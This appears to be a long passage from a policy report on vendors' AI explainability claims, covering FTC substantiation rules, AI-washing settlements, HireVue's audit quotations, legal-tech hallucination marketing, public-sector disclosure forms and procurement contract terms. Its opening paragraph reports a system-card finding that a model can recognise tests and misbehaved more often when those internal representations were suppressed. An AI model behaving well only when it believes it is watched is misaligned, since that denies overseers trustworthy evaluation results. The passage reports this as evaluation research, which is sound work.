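The best argument for examining model internals comes from safety testing. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only then, and further testing from the outside cannot rule that out. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a search for internal representations of being in a test. When researchers suppressed some of these representations, the model misbehaved more often in certain tests. This is useful evidence about how far to trust the model's good test results, and its answers alone could not have provided it.

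OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is also some evidence that the firm's methods are useful. OpenAI has many other ways of studying its models, yet after a serious incident it considered paying billions for Goodfire and then gave the firm access to its training runs. OpenAI's engineers can check any lead from a feature by retraining the model or changing the data. Even DeepMind's negative result supports reading a model's internals for some purposes, because the linear probe that performed best also reads them.

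However, nearly all the evidence comes from developers studying their own models with full access. Few customers could repeat the work, and a price offered for a company reflects expectations more than results. Published successes give little idea of how often the same effort fails, which is why the figure of a quarter is unusual and helpful. The tests can also mislead. Barez and colleagues describe how, when researchers block one route through a model, another can take over, so a feature may have mattered to an answer even if removing it changes nothing.

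Moshkovitz and colleagues severely criticize most explanation research, but they exempt work on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. They object to methods that claim to explain something to the people who use or rely on a model. The exemption is reasonable, but it stops applying once a company turns the same research into a product and tells customers that they will know why the model answered as it did.

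On the evidence so far, the methods can help a developer's engineers decide what to investigate, and sometimes how much weight to give a safety test. It is a much stronger assertion that they can be used to explain to the insurer's customer why the agent refused a claim. Supporting that assertion would require a published success rate on ordinary insurance claims, including those for which the method found nothing.

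## Which inflated claims have been caught

In the US, a company must have evidence for a factual marketing claim before publishing it. Lawyers call this evidence *substantiation*. A vendor needs it, for example, before telling American insurers that its software gives the real reason for every refused insurance claim. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1984), which polices US advertising, set out the standard in a policy statement and has recently applied it to several AI products.

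### What a company needs before it makes a claim

The FTC requires a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim, including claims that an advertisement only implies. How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of claim and product, the consequences if the claim is false, the benefits if it is true, the cost of getting the evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field would want. A company that mentions evidence must have at least the evidence it mentions, so a company that says "tests prove" needs more support than one that makes a plain claim. Zest AI made this kind of claim when it said that research papers "validated" its methods. Evidence that a company gathers later doesn't excuse the original claim, though the FTC may decide not to sue if the claim turns out to be true.

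A vendor that faithfully copies an overstated abstract hasn't inflated the claim, but it may still lack a reasonable basis for making it. So may a customer that repeats the vendor's claim. Lustigman and Greenbaum (2026) warn companies in *Substantiate Your AI Claims Before They Become AI-Washing Challenges* not to treat a vendor's marketing as their own evidence. A bank that repeats a vendor's white paper to its borrowers needs to know what testing supports it.

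Expert opinion is a poor guide to how much evidence an explanation needs. There is no agreed test of faithfulness, so a vendor could probably find an expert to endorse whichever test its product had passed.

"Our AI is explainable" may be too vague to be false, because official definitions of the word differ widely. Advertising law also requires no evidence for *puffery*, which ANA (2024), a US advertisers' association, describes as obvious hyperbole and other claims that nobody can measure. ANA adds that a statement can be puffery in one context and an objective claim in another. For example, if a lender's tender asks whether the system can tell each refused applicant why they were refused, and the vendor answers "Yes, our AI is explainable", the lender will reasonably conclude that it can. The law firm Kelley Drye, in *Advertising and Marketing Standards*, advises that a company must be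 able to support any objective claim a reasonable consumer might take from its advertising.

The claim "gives the actual reasons for each decision" is much easier to test, because "each" means that one counterexample disproves it. An explanation tool would provide one if it gave the applicant's debt as the reason for a rejection in the earlier example, where the lender automatically rejects anyone who applied in the past 30 days.

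### Five companies that settled

US authorities have acted against several companies over what they said about their AI. The table covers five of the best-documented cases. All five companies settled, so no court weighed the evidence.

| Company | Claim | What the authority alleged or found | Outcome | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IntelliVision | Facial recognition with zero gender or racial bias, and among the most accurate on the market | No adequate evidence for either | Order: no such claims without reliable testing | Bias and accuracy |
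| Workado | Detects AI-written text with 98% accuracy | About 53% on non-academic text | Order: keep evidence, notify customers | Accuracy |
| Pieces Technologies | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | "Likely inaccurate" | Five-year agreement, no fine | Accuracy |
| Delphia | AI uses clients' data to choose investments | It lacked the AI it described | $225,000 penalty | Whether it used AI as claimed |
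| Global Predictions | "First regulated AI financial advisor" | False | $175,000 penalty | Whether it used AI as claimed |

None of these cases concerned an explanation. They do show what kind of claim an authority can challenge.

The FTC alleged that IntelliVision, which sold facial recognition software for home security systems, advertised that the software had been trained on millions of faces when it had been trained on images of about 100,000 people and software-generated variants of those images. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, NIST test results also undermined the company's claims. The FTC later finalized its order against the company by a vote of five to none.

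Workado's case most closely resembles the inflation found in explanation research, where a result on one type of data becomes a claim about all data. In its official analysis, *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025), the FTC alleges that the company's model could accurately classify only academic writing, while customers were using it to check marketing copy. The proposed order required Workado to post a description of its evidence within a day of making a claim about the product.

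The FTC's press announcement also limits the 53% figure to "general-purpose content", which excludes academic writing, the one kind of text the model could supposedly handle. But the announcement quotes an official who left out that limit and said the product "did no better than a coin toss".

Pieces Technologies makes software that summarises patients' conditions for hospital staff. In *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the Texas Attorney General announces a finding that Pieces made deceptive claims about accuracy. Two sentences later, he makes the much weaker claim that the company's figures "were likely inaccurate and may have deceived hospitals".

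Pieces denied any wrongdoing and stood by its figure. *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*, in The HIPAA Journal, reports the company's complaint that the press release misrepresented an agreement that never mentions the safety of its products. Pieces also pointed out that there is no industry-wide system for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries. A vendor of AI explanations could make the same defense. The agreement deals with the lack of a standard by requiring Pieces to define any measure it advertises, disclose how it calculated the result, and tell customers about known limitations. Under the same terms, a vendor advertising "95% faithful explanations" would have to name the test it used.

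The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2024), which regulates US investment firms, brought cases against two investment advisers. It found that between 2019 and 2023, one of them, Delphia, had claimed AI and machine learning capabilities it didn't have. Neither firm admitted or denied the findings.

### Cases about explanations

Two 2026 surveys by US law firms include no case that depended on whether a system's explanations were true. Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026) covers regulators, private lawsuits and industry self-regulation, and notes that federal regulators have become less active while states and private claimants continue to bring cases. Lustigman and Greenbaum add newer cases. In one, the FTC challenged Cox Media Group and two marketing agencies over a service that supposedly targeted advertisements by listening to people's conversations through their devices. According to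 the FTC, the service did not listen to conversations, and the companies paid nearly $1 million to settle.

Neither survey aims to be complete, and both concentrate on the US, so a case could exist elsewhere. In the UK, the law firm CMS argues in *LLM let you down?* that exaggerated marketing and half-truths from sales staff could support a claim against a software vendor. That would cover a false promise about explanations, but this is a law firm's view of what is possible, and CMS describes no judgment involving such a promise.

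The disputed claim in the Cox case described how a system worked internally, as did Delphia's claim about its use of client data and IntelliVision's about its training images. Regulators can evidently investigate such claims when the facts are on record. Whether a named input was the main reason for a decision is harder to settle, because no company keeps a record of that.

Two disputes came closer to being about explanation. In *CK*, the Austrian credit case, a company argued that it had explained a customer's score well enough, and lost. But the customer was enforcing a legal right to information, and the case didn't depend on the company's advertising. The other dispute was a complaint to the FTC about HireVue, an American company that sells recorded video interviews and automated assessments to employers. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, had filed the complaint about a year earlier (EPIC,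 2021). It objected to HireVue's "opaque algorithms" and use of facial recognition, and said that HireVue didn't give candidates their scores or the factors and logic behind them.

In January 2021, HireVue announced that it had stopped building facial analysis into new assessments. EPIC linked the change to its own complaint and the public outcry. HireVue said its research had found that analysing faces no longer added much once software could analyse language well. The same press release gave the results of an outside audit, which is where HireVue's claims began to grow.

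### HireVue's audit

The auditor was ORCAA, a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, a well-known critic of harmful algorithms. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers only the use of HireVue's ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, such as students. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, reviewed documents and agreed a list of improvements with the company. The report states that this "was not a comprehensive audit" and that it didn't cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes such as a candidate's future sales. ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on which improvements were finished.

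One sentence from the audit has since appeared in at least three of HireVue's own documents.

| Document | The assessments that "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ORCAA's report, December 2020 | "The assessments" | One use case, "not necessarily common or representative" of the business |
| Press release, January 2021 | "[HireVue] assessments" | An early-career assessment, "as a representative use case" |
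| Blog post, the same day | "The HireVue assessments" | "A representative pre-built assessment" |
| Guide for buyers, undated but citing a 2026 document | "Hirevue assessments" | None |

In its press release, HireVue (2021) used square brackets to show that it had altered the quotation. The brackets were gone when Zuloaga (2021) quoted the sentence in the blog post *Industry leadership*. Both documents mentioned that the audit concerned early-career hiring and where readers could get the full report. The guide HireVue wrote to help buyers with procurement questionnaires gives neither the audit's scope nor its date. Its answer to whether HireVue has had an independent bias audit is "Yes", followed by a sentence that seems to cover every assessment the company sells.

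Several news outlets accused HireVue of misrepresenting the audit. In The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, said that turning the audit into marketing undermined the whole field. HireVue replied that it had published the report and had stated which scenario it covered. Its chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, said ORCAA had asked to study a single use case, and that the one they chose overlapped substantially with the assessments most candidates take. If so, it might be fair to call the case "representative", since ORCAA wrote only that it was "not necessarily" representative. But HireVue gave no figures for the overlap, and the audit did not cover custom assessments, however large the overlap was.

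HireVue could have made the better argument that ORCAA had encouraged it to pick a challenging case, and that passing a hard test can be stronger evidence than passing an average one. The audit also changed how HireVue scored candidates. About 5% of videos went to a human reviewer because they contained too little to score, and the analysis found that this happened more often to minority candidates, mainly because they gave more very short answers. HireVue began scoring those answers automatically, which closed the gap.

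The guide also drops a qualifier from the finding of a second audit, which said that "in general" HireVue met or exceeded industry standards for creating assessments. HireVue's 2021 announcement kept the words "in general". HireVue could show outside scrutiny of bias without the old quotations, because it began a wider external audit in January 2023, covering race and gender across several job levels, and the guide mentions yearly third-party audits.

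HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025) reports that 80% of candidates enjoyed the experience, based on feedback from 1.5 million people. The guide repeats that figure and three other percentages from the statement, but attributes them to feedback from "174+ million candidates". Somebody probably confused the number of people who had taken an assessment with the number who had given feedback.

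### What HireVue's explainability statement explains

HireVue published its first explainability statement in March 2022. The announcement (HireVue, 2022) describes the statement as "reviewed by" the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, but doesn't report what the ICO thought of it. A reader could easily take "reviewed" to mean "approved". HireVue also promises its customers, who are employers, "meaningful information about the logic involved". That phrase comes from the GDPR, which instead gives the right to this information to the person affected by the decision.

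The 2025 version is a useful document. It sets out how software turns a recorded interview into a score:

1. A transcription program converts the candidate's speech to text.
2. A language model converts the text to a list of numbers. HireVue has 19 of these models, one for each quality it measures, such as adaptability.
3. Another model converts the numbers to a score, having learned from the ratings that trained people gave to similar answers.

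According to the statement, the system ignores facial expressions, body language and tone of voice. This claim is specific enough for anyone with access to the software to check. HireVue also acknowledges that candidates must take any challenge to the employer, which makes the final decision. A candidate with a low adaptability score will learn how the system works in general, but not which part of their answer lowered the score. HireVue does, however, provide a feedback report that employers can pass on.

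HireVue's guide for buyers goes further, answering the question "Is the model explainable?" by saying that its analysis identifies which sentences and phrases "drove the score". This is a claim about faithfulness, and a tester could check it by deleting those sentences and scoring the interview again. The guide also reports a correlation of 0.69 between the model's scores and expert raters' scores across 99,411 answers. That is respectable evidence that the model scores answers much as people do, but it isn't evidence that the highlighted sentences affected the score. An undated HireVue help page is more modest about individual results, saying that why a score differs from a recruiter's opinion "can be complicated to answer". But one reason it gives is that the model is "non- biased", which is a stronger claim than any in the audit and close to the one that got IntelliVision into trouble.

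### Citations as protection against invented cases

Lawyers have a professional duty to check their sources, and a judge can fine them for citing a case that doesn't exist. Companies selling AI for legal research therefore had good reason to promise that their products wouldn't invent cases. Most used *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which software searches a database and a language model writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Readers can click such a link to see the source, so the answer appears to come with its own explanation.

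Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested the promise in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) by putting more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The products hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. In one example, Westlaw, a Thomson Reuters product, attributed a rule to a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules. Retrieval did seem to improve on a language model alone. The journal version (2025) adds that marketing often left "hallucination" undefined, so buyers couldn't tell which risks a product reduced.

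LexisNexis had qualified its promise in a spring 2024 blog post, saying it promised hallucination-free links rather than perfection. The Stanford error rate doesn't directly refute that narrower claim, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the sentence beside it. But a lawyer who remembers only "hallucination-free" will expect much more.

In *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* (2026), Damien Charlotin compared archived web pages with current ones to trace what happened to vendors' claims about hallucinations. Charlotin is a lawyer and data scientist who keeps a database of court filings with AI hallucinations.

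| Vendor | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| LexisNexis | "Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations" | "Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations", at the same address |
| Casetext, now part of Thomson Reuters | The product "does not make up facts" | Reduces hallucinations; users should verify everything |
| vLex | "Safeguarding against hallucination" | "Trust but verify" |
| UnlikelyAI | Hallucination-free, as its main selling point | Phrase dropped, though still implied |
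| Harvey | Little sign of any such promise | Published its own hallucination rate in October 2024 |

LexisNexis removed the old title and opening paragraph, but the original stayed up on its Australian site. One party in a US case quoted the opening paragraph to explain why they had relied on the product, but the attorney was still fined $3,500.

Charlotin expected to find that vendors had once promised perfection and then retreated. The main vendors had been more cautious than that, though most had overclaimed to some degree. The comparison covers only written marketing, and sales staff may have promised more. Vendors are not always to blame, either. One lawyer who filed invented cases relied on the product even though the vendor had said only that safeguards would "minimize" hallucinations.

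Vendors pushed back against the Stanford study, but according to Charlotin they couldn't dispute that their products sometimes hallucinated. Charlotin also considers the study badly out of date, and calls people who still cite it against vendors in 2026 "foolish and cringe". The study tested products from 2024, and current ones are much better. But its error rates are still good evidence of whether vendors' 2024 claims were true at the time.

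Charlotin's database also can't show which products are worst today, because only about 10% of its entries name the tool, as eDiscovery Today's *Attorneys Are Blaming Legal AI* (2026) reports. ChatGPT, which isn't a specialist legal product, is named most often. Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told Lerner of Law360 Pulse that buyers who can't compare products have to work from "a set of marketing claims". Ho wants law firms to use their buying power to demand public tests.

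### Sound claims, or untested ones

Most explanation claims may be sound, which would explain why they rarely get companies into trouble. Some clearly are. HireVue's description of its three-step process is specific and checkable, and Harvey published its error rate and still sold legal software. Charlotin's findings are also a reason not to assume the worst, since the marketing was more careful than a knowledgeable critic had expected.

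But there would be few cases even if many claims were false. A judge can discover an invented court case by looking it up. Workado's 98% accuracy claim failed because somebody could test the product on texts of known origin and count the mistakes. A refused applicant has no similar way to discover that the stated reason is wrong, and the lender can discover it only by testing the tool. Company claims about AI are generally hard to verify, according to a researcher cited in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing*, and claims about reasons are harder to verify than most.

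Under US law, a vendor's claim can be a violation even when harm is hard to show, because the FTC can treat the lack of a reasonable basis as a violation in itself. The FTC could therefore ask a vendor what evidence it held on the day it published the claim. It may have asked already, since it makes such requests privately and rarely announces an investigation before the end. But an agency with limited staff will still tend to choose cases with a clear number and an obvious victim.

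The second explanation fits the record better. Where someone has compared the documents closely, as with Zest AI's white paper or HireVue's guide, they have found stronger claims next to sound ones. No authority is known to have objected to either document. Two companies are far too few to estimate how common this is, and both attracted attention because they publish more than most.

Authorities can also investigate without a complaint. When the ICO reviewed companies that sell AI for recruitment, it found at least one that described its accuracy as only "at least better than random", according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI in recruitment*. The ICO considered that accuracy too low to show that the software treated people's data fairly. (Simmons & Simmons also helped write HireVue's explainability statement.)

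## What vendors disclose when buyers ask

A buyer can challenge a vendor's claims without waiting for a regulator. It can ask questions before it signs, when the vendor has the most reason to answer. *Disclosure* here means whatever the vendor chooses to write in reply. It counts as evidence only if it gives the buyer a way to check it.

Suppose a vendor writes on a form that its chatbot answers residents' questions with 90% accuracy. The form is evidence only that the vendor made the claim. If the vendor also attaches a test report listing the questions, the people who marked the answers and the mistakes they found, the buyer has evidence about the chatbot and can repeat the test. A vague answer doesn't prove that the product is bad, though, since a vendor with an excellent chatbot may fill out the form carelessly.

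### A requirement that every bidder meets

A council buying software to rank housing applications by urgency might write in its tender, "The system must be explainable." Three companies might bid. One sells a scorecard that staff can read, another sells a neural network with a chart of Shapley values for each applicant, and the third sells a language model that writes a paragraph of reasons after each ranking.

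All three answer "Yes". None is lying, because the council didn't say which of the many definitions of explainability it meant. The evaluator gives each bid full marks, so the requirement doesn't affect who wins. The council then records the winner's "yes" as "Explainability: met", and a councillor tells a public meeting that residents will be able to understand their ranking, though nobody has tested whether they can.

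The council would learn more by asking, "What reasons will an applicant with a low ranking receive, and what test shows that they match what the system did?" The first company could show the applicant's points. The second would need to test its Shapley values on its own model, and the third would need something like the planted-hint experiments on reasoning text. A bidder with no such test could say so, which would also help the council.

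### What 39 completed forms contained

*Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors write when American public bodies ask about AI. The questions come from the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments that formed in 2023 and now has more than 600 public-sector members. Its AI FactSheet has 23 open-ended questions on topics such as a system's purpose, training data, performance and governance. Hundreds of vendors have used the form. Vendors must complete it to join the coalition, which publishes completed forms in a searchable registry.

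The researchers collected 39 FactSheets submitted by October 2025, some of which were not public. They also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They scored the forms with a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American campaign group. Two researchers independently rated each form on four subjects, giving 1 for minimal disclosure, 2 for partial and 3 for substantive, then settled their disagreements by discussion.

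Vendors did best at describing their systems' purpose and limits, where 16 of the 39 forms scored 3. On training data, 22 forms scored 1, ten scored 2 and seven scored 3. Even in the forms that scored 2, vendors rarely stated how they had obtained the data or which people it described. One permitting tool, for instance, was trained on "historical project files" from unnamed municipalities.

Of the 39 forms, 21 contained no performance results, though 18 of those mentioned a performance measure without giving a number for it. (The paper also gives the number of forms with the lowest evaluation score as 22, a minor discrepancy.) None of the reported results came from a publicly available dataset, so a buyer couldn't use them to compare two products.

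Vendors often said little about governance too. The form has a space for them to share anything relevant about their responsible AI strategy, but many left it blank, gave a broken link or replied that the work was "in progress".

The answers in this table come from the forms, and the second column gives some of what a buyer would still need to ask.

| Vendor's answer | What the buyer still doesn't know |
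|---|---|
| "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | Which questions, how many, and who marked the answers |
| Trained on "tens of thousands of images" | What the images show and where they came from |
| "70 to 90 percent reduction in report-writing time" | Whether the reports are correct |
| Manages bias through "a mandatory human review process" | What the reviewers look for and how often they overrule the system |

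The third answer illustrates a problem with open questions. The vendor answered the FactSheet's question about performance by reporting time saved. That is sensible information to give a busy department, but it doesn't measure the quality of the reports the software writes.

Kuehnert and colleagues judged whether a reader could interpret the vendors' claims on the forms, but they didn't test the systems. The coalition's own review mostly checks that a form is complete, so a form could pass even if all its numbers were wrong. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgment about which of the 23 questions corresponded to each part of the rubric. All the vendors had chosen to deal with a coalition that asks for disclosure. Vendors who avoid such groups may well disclose less, though the study can't show this.

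### What the forms reveal about how a system reaches its outputs

The study's four scored subjects are use and context, governance, training data, and evaluation. None covers how a system arrives at an output, so the study does not count how many vendors claimed to explain their systems' outputs or offered support for such a claim.

A claim that an explanation matches the model is a claim about performance, so it needs a test result, just as an accuracy claim does. Over half the vendors gave no results even for accuracy, which is easier to measure and which customers ask about more often, so few of them are likely to have published a faithfulness test.

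Vendors also told the researchers that they were most reluctant to put their methods in writing. Some forms offered reassurance instead of detail, such as a promise of "thoughtful design" which "ensures you can use AI safely, responsibly, and ethically". No experiment could disprove that claim, yet the word "ensures" presents it as a guarantee.

Some buyers don't ask how the software works. A finance specialist in a small city told the researchers that they didn't care about the programming and wanted to know "how does it solve the problem?" That is reasonable for software that spots potholes, because the city can send someone to look at the road, but when software ranks housing applicants, solving the problem includes knowing the reasons for the ranking.

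### Why vendors hold back

The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had several reasons for keeping their answers short. One was freedom of information law, which lets competitors request documents that a public body holds. One vendor worried that whatever it wrote "could get right into your competitor's hands", and another described its methods as "our edge". Small companies without lawyers worried most about these requests.

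Many vendors also don't know the answers. A company that builds a permit assistant on a large developer's language model can't see what data the developer used to train it. Some vendors used the FactSheet to state where their responsibility ended. Several interviewees suggested replacing the open questions with a checklist of common models, since "everyone is using GPT".

Vendors also openly acknowledged a marketing motive. The registry may be where a customer first sees a product, and one vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. The coalition encouraged this by making the forms public and searchable. The same form therefore served to both promote a product and assess its risks, and vendors mostly used it for promotion.

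These are good reasons to withhold prompts, source code and another company's training data, but much weaker reasons to withhold test results. The permit assistant's vendor can measure how often the product gives wrong advice without knowing anything about the model's training. It can also let a city test the product on 200 of the city's own cases without revealing how it works. If a vendor cites trade secrets when a buyer asks for an error rate, the buyer should ask the vendor to explain what secret the rate would reveal.

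Most of the vendors supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would help them stand out from competitors. A company that has paid for proper tests gains little from a form on which a claim of "high accuracy" looks as good as a test result.

### The form as the start of a conversation

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the FactSheet is still useful, mainly for starting a relationship in which a city and a vendor agree on terms and the city learns what to ask next. One vendor wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case". That answer is close to useless as disclosure, but a city could reply by describing its own use and asking how the system performs there.

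A privacy specialist in a large city described a vendor that answered imperfectly but honestly because "they knew it wasn't a 'gotcha'". This is a reason not to treat every form as an exam, since vendors that expect to lose marks for admitting weaknesses will stop admitting them.

The evidence for this more hopeful view is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes mainly from interviews, and many of the interviewees were active in the coalition. The researchers worked with the coalition's leadership and took part in its meetings, which gave them good access but made them participants as well as observers. They didn't compare purchases that involved a long dialogue with those that didn't. Dialogue also requires someone at the city with enough expertise to take part, and both vendors and agencies said that such expertise was often missing.

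Even so, their advice is sound. They recommend that the coalition not base its quality certification on FactSheets alone, and that cities combine the forms with independent audits, trial projects or testing. They also suggest that governments tell one another how products have worked out. A buyer may well learn more from a frank phone call to a city that has used the software for a year than from all 23 answers.

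### Financial firms that buy their AI

Banks and insurers might be expected to do better than a small city because they have risk departments and supervisors. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey on the subject, run jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's conduct regulator. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full version.

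The firms are buying more of their AI from outside. Third-party products made up 39% of the systems they reported, up from 33% in 2024. Among systems that firms rated highly material, meaning most important to the business, the share rose from 35% to 53%. Different firms answered in different years, so some of the increase may come from the change in respondents.

凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times, adds that only 24% of the surveyed firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party systems, while 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a few firms must have given both answers. The Chinese word used to describe the assurances can mean either safety or security, so the 81% may have as much to do with protecting data as with how the systems work. It would be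 a mistake to quote it as the share of firms that take explanations on trust.

Central Banking's *AI is a double-edged sword for cyber security* reports that 46% of firms in the 2024 survey had only a partial understanding of their AI, while a third claimed a complete one. It is unclear what those firms meant by "complete", since the arithmetic of a neural network is hard to follow.

A well-drafted guarantee from a solvent company can be worth a lot, and relying on a supplier's assurance can be reasonable if the firm would notice that the assurance was wrong. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported periodic reviews of their systems. Some firms do seem bothered by limited transparency, which 34% named as a major constraint on adopting third-party AI.

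The firms reported all of these figures themselves. The regulators present them as evidence about the firms that took part, not about the industry as a whole.

### What purchasing rules ask for

The White House's Office of Management and Budget has issued two recent memoranda on how US federal agencies buy AI. M-25-22, from April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), followed in December and requires agencies to make sure that the language models they buy are truthful and ideologically neutral.

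An agency that wants to buy a language model must ask the vendor for:

- its acceptable use policy;
- *cards* that summarise the model, system or data, often including how the developer trained the model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests;
- user guides or similar material;
- a way for users to report outputs that break the two principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

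An agency can ask for more if the planned use justifies it. The optional list is considerably better than the compulsory one because it includes the results of the vendor's bias tests together with the method, which most FactSheets lacked. It also includes features that make a model cite its sources or otherwise show where an output came from, which is the closest M-26-04 comes to explanation.

Vought requires each agency to get enough information from the vendor to decide for itself whether the model complies. The memorandum doesn't require the agency to run its own tests, or anyone else to check the vendor's documents. Vought also accepts that an agency buying through a reseller may get less information, because the reseller depends on the developer's cooperation. The FactSheet vendors described the same problem.

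A vendor that has supplied the four required items could truthfully advertise that it "provides the documents federal buyers must request". If it later advertised that it "meets federal standards for explainable AI", it would be exaggerating, because M-26-04 sets no such standard and the government may not have verified the documents.

M-26-04 is stronger on consequences. Vought advises agencies to identify the relevant requirements as *material* to eligibility and payment, meaning important enough for the agency to end the contract if the vendor refuses to fix a breach. Agencies must include terms on the two principles in new contracts for language models, and add them to existing ones where practicable. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it. An agency that also wants explanations would have to write its own terms for them, and could designate those terms as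 material too.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI, which public buyers can choose to use, address explanation directly. The 2023 version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to help the public body explain an individual result to the person concerned, including the key factors and what change in the input would have led to a different result. It also provides for audits. The clauses grew out of the city of Amsterdam's standard purchasing terms, which separate information about how a supplier built a system from an explanation of a particular result. A public body that adopts the clauses can enforce the supplier's promise, but it still has to find out whether the "key factors" it is given actually determined the result.

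Buyers could also ask narrower questions. Kuehnert and colleagues point to New York City's Local Law 144, which specifies the measures that bias audits of automated hiring tools must use. They suggest that researchers study whether such specific demands get better answers than open questions. There is no agreed equivalent for explanations, so a buyer who wants a measure will have to choose one and defend the choice.

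### Contract terms that a buyer can enforce

A completed form may not bind the vendor. Many software contracts contain an *entire agreement* clause, under which the signed contract replaces anything the parties said or wrote earlier. If the council's housing contract has one, the vendor's "yes" in the tender may have little legal effect when an applicant complains. The simplest remedy is to attach the vendor's answers to the contract and have the vendor warrant that they are true.

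That works only if the answers could turn out to be false, so the council needs a checkable promise like the one suggested for the hospital tool. The vendor could promise, for example, that in at least 85% of cases the council selects, changing the first listed reason to a typical value alters the applicant's score more than doing the same to any other listed reason. The 85% is invented, and the council might prefer another measure.

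Four kinds of term then give the buyer something to enforce. The wording in this table is also invented.

| Term | Wording that gives the buyer little | Wording the buyer can use |
|---|---|---|
| Right to test | "The supplier will give reasonable assistance with enquiries" | The council or its contractor may run 500 cases of its choice before acceptance and again each year |
| Access | "Documentation is available on request" | A test account that returns the same scores and reasons as the live system |
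| Notice of changes | "The supplier may improve the service from time to time" | 30 days' notice of any change to the model or the explanation method, with the old version available for comparison |
| Remedy | "The supplier will use reasonable efforts to correct faults" | A fix within 60 days, then a lower fee, then the right to leave without charge |

A contract that gives the buyer a right to test should also say what the buyer may do with the results. Some software licences forbid customers from publishing benchmarks, so a city under such a licence couldn't publish its results to warn other cities. The contract should also say who pays for testing. If the buyer must pay the supplier's daily rate for every test, it will probably test only once.

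Buyers tend to ask for either too much access or too little. The *access level* is how much of a system an outsider can examine. At the lowest level, they see only documents. The second level lets them send the system queries and see its outputs, the third adds its explanations, and the highest gives them the full model and its data. Vought advises agencies to avoid compelling vendors to disclose model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. The council doesn't need the weights, because it can check the 85% promise with only queries, scores and reasons. But if a vendor claims to explain a model by its internal features, nobody can check that claim without access to the model's internals.

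Buyers can easily forget to ask vendors for notice of changes. A test result applies only to the version the buyer tested, and a vendor may replace its product's underlying model several times during a five-year contract. Citing M-25-22, Vought tells agencies only to consider requiring updated disclosures when a vendor adds AI features or components. A vendor that builds on another company's model may not hear about changes in advance, so a realistic clause would require notice as soon as the vendor knows, followed by a new test.

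The remedy for a failed explanation test has to be one the buyer would use. A city that has moved all its housing applications onto one system won't terminate the contract over a failed test, and the vendor knows this. A smaller penalty, such as withholding part of the fee until the system passes, is more credible. The city should also be able to switch off the explanations and tell applicants why it did so, since a misleading explanation can be worse than none.

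Vendors can fairly object that such terms cost money. A company with ten staff might decide not to bid, leaving the city with large suppliers, who are the least likely to negotiate. For a tool that drafts meeting notes, the full set of terms would be excessive. Cities that buy similar products could share the cost of one test, and the GovAI Coalition already brings them together.

If a vendor advertises that its system's reasons are right 95% of the time but will only guarantee 70% when negotiating the contract, a council using the system for decisions that affect people's housing or income should plan for 70%.

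## Checks a buyer or auditor can carry out

The tests a buyer or auditor can run depend on their level of access to the system, which researchers usually describe by colour. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as the ability to send a system inputs and study its outputs. White-box access covers everything inside the model, and grey-box access covers some of it. Outside-the-box access covers material such as code, training data and the developer's own test results.

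The term "grey-box" is used in different ways. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for access to logs, prompts and configuration but not the model's weights, which is the access a company typically has when it deploys somebody else's model. A buyer whose contract promises "grey-box access" could therefore get a partial view of the model's internals or none, so the contract should list what the buyer will be able to see.

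### With documents only

A buyer who has only the vendor's paperwork can still turn "explainable" into a testable claim. The buyer needs to specify who must be able to do what, with which explanation, and how often they must get it right. For the council that ranks housing applications, the claim might read, "In at least 80% of cases, a housing officer who has read the listed reasons can correctly tell which of two changes would raise an applicant's ranking."

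Writing this statement takes about half a day and needs people who know the job, but no technical skill. They may find that the officer needs to spot mistakes while the applicant needs to know what to do next, in which case the council would need a second statement about applicants. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as judging evidence against a specified claim, a scope and a set of criteria. If the tender asks only for an "explainable" system, an auditor has no specified claim to judge.

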